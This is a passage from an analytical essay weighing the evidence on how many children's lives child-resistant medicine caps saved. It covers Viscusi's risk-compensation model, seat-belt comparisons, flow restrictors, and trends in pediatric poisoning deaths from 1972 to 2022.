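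Rodgers and Viscusi may also have had sympathies. Rodgers (2021), a paper on laundry packets, lists his employer as the CPSC, the agency that runs the cap rules, and Viscusi has long criticized costly regulation. Neither fact is a reason to reject the results, but an independent reanalysis of poisonings and deaths together would be more convincing than either study alone.

CPSC staff have also published higher totals. The agency's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* estimates that caps on aspirin and prescription medicines saved about 700 lives, and *Chasing red herrings*, a study of cap design, cites a later staff figure of more than 900. Both figures come from the same agency as Rodgers's results, so they aren't independent confirmation.

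On balance, the caps probably saved several hundred lives. The evidence that they made parents careless is weaker, and Viscusi's figure of 3,500 extra poisonings a year is not established.

### How large is risk compensation?

The lulling effect is a form of risk compensation. Viscusi's 2006 paper distinguishes it from a more rational form. A driver who correctly believes that a seat belt reduces the harm from a crash might choose to drive a little faster. A parent who thinks a child-resistant cap is childproof overestimates the protection it gives.

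The paper models the rational form with an accident risk p(e, f), where e is the person's effort to be careful and f is the strictness of the safeguard. Effort has a cost v(e), and an accident costs z. The person chooses the effort that minimizes

v(e) + p(e, f)·z

They therefore add effort until a little more would cost as much as the harm it prevented. If a stricter safeguard means that extra effort prevents less harm, they choose less effort. The overall effect of the safeguard on risk is then

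dp/df = p_f + p_e·(de/df)

The first term, p_f, is the reduction in risk if people don't change their behavior. The second is the risk they add back by taking less care. It is positive because extra effort lowers risk (p_e < 0) and a stricter safeguard lowers effort (de/df < 0).

Viscusi points out that if people judge a safeguard correctly, their added carelessness can outweigh its protection only under strong assumptions. If a cap stops 80% of children, careless storage would have to let children get hold of capped bottles five times as often for poisonings from those bottles to return to their old level. The danger is greater if people overestimate the safeguard, or if they also become careless about things it doesn't protect, such as uncapped bottles, where no cap offsets the extra risk.

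Researchers have used similar reasoning to look for risk compensation among drivers. A seat belt doesn't protect pedestrians or motorcyclists, so if belts lead people to drive more dangerously, more people outside the car should die. Viscusi cites a review and new analysis by Glenn Blomquist that found such an increase. But a 2003 study by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav looked for risk compensation and didn't find it.

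Viscusi calls the evidence on seat-belt rules inconclusive, and it doesn't give designers a typical figure to apply to other safeguards. He considers the evidence on medicine caps clearer, but Rodgers's results make that hard to accept. Designers would do better to measure how people behave with a new safeguard than to assume that people will cancel out a fixed share of its benefit.

Flow restrictors protect children even when someone has left the cap off. These small pieces of plastic in the neck of a bottle slow the release of liquid medicine. Scientific American's *Why a Safety Device That Can Stop Overdoses by Kids* reports that they cost pennies each. Drug makers added them to children's acetaminophen after a 2011 pledge, but concerns about cost and regulators' inaction held back wider use.

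### The long-run count

In 1972, 216 American children under five died from poisoning by medicines and household chemicals. *Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities From 1972 Through 2018* (Qin, 2020) reports an average of about 24 deaths a year for 2016 to 2018, a fall of 89%. Non-opioid painkillers and similar medicines, including aspirin and acetaminophen, caused only three deaths in those three years.

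Caps were only one reason for the decline. If deaths had stayed at the 1972 level, about 4,320 children would have died from 1973 to 1992. Qin's yearly figures add up to 1,466 deaths, about 2,850 fewer. Rodgers's two estimates of the deaths prevented by medicine caps total 550, about a fifth of the difference. Caps on household chemicals presumably prevented some of the others, and better treatment probably prevented more. Deaths may also have been unusually high in 1972, since they fell by 31% the next year.

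The switch to caps that older adults could open had no obvious effect on total deaths. Deaths averaged 36 a year in the five years before the 1998 deadline and 31 in the five years from 1998, but officials changed how they classified deaths in 1999, and some manufacturers may have switched early. The easier caps may still have prevented nonfatal poisonings.

Deaths have since risen again. CPSC (2024) counted 98 in 2022, 66% more than in 2021, and attributed 59 of them to narcotics and hallucinogens, up from 33 a year earlier. In *Fentanyl Deaths Among Children Soar in Latest Report*, Commissioner Peter Feldman blamed the increase on fentanyl, although the agency's report didn't name a cause. If he is right, better caps would do little to reverse the increase, because illegally sold fentanyl doesn't come in child-resistant bottles.
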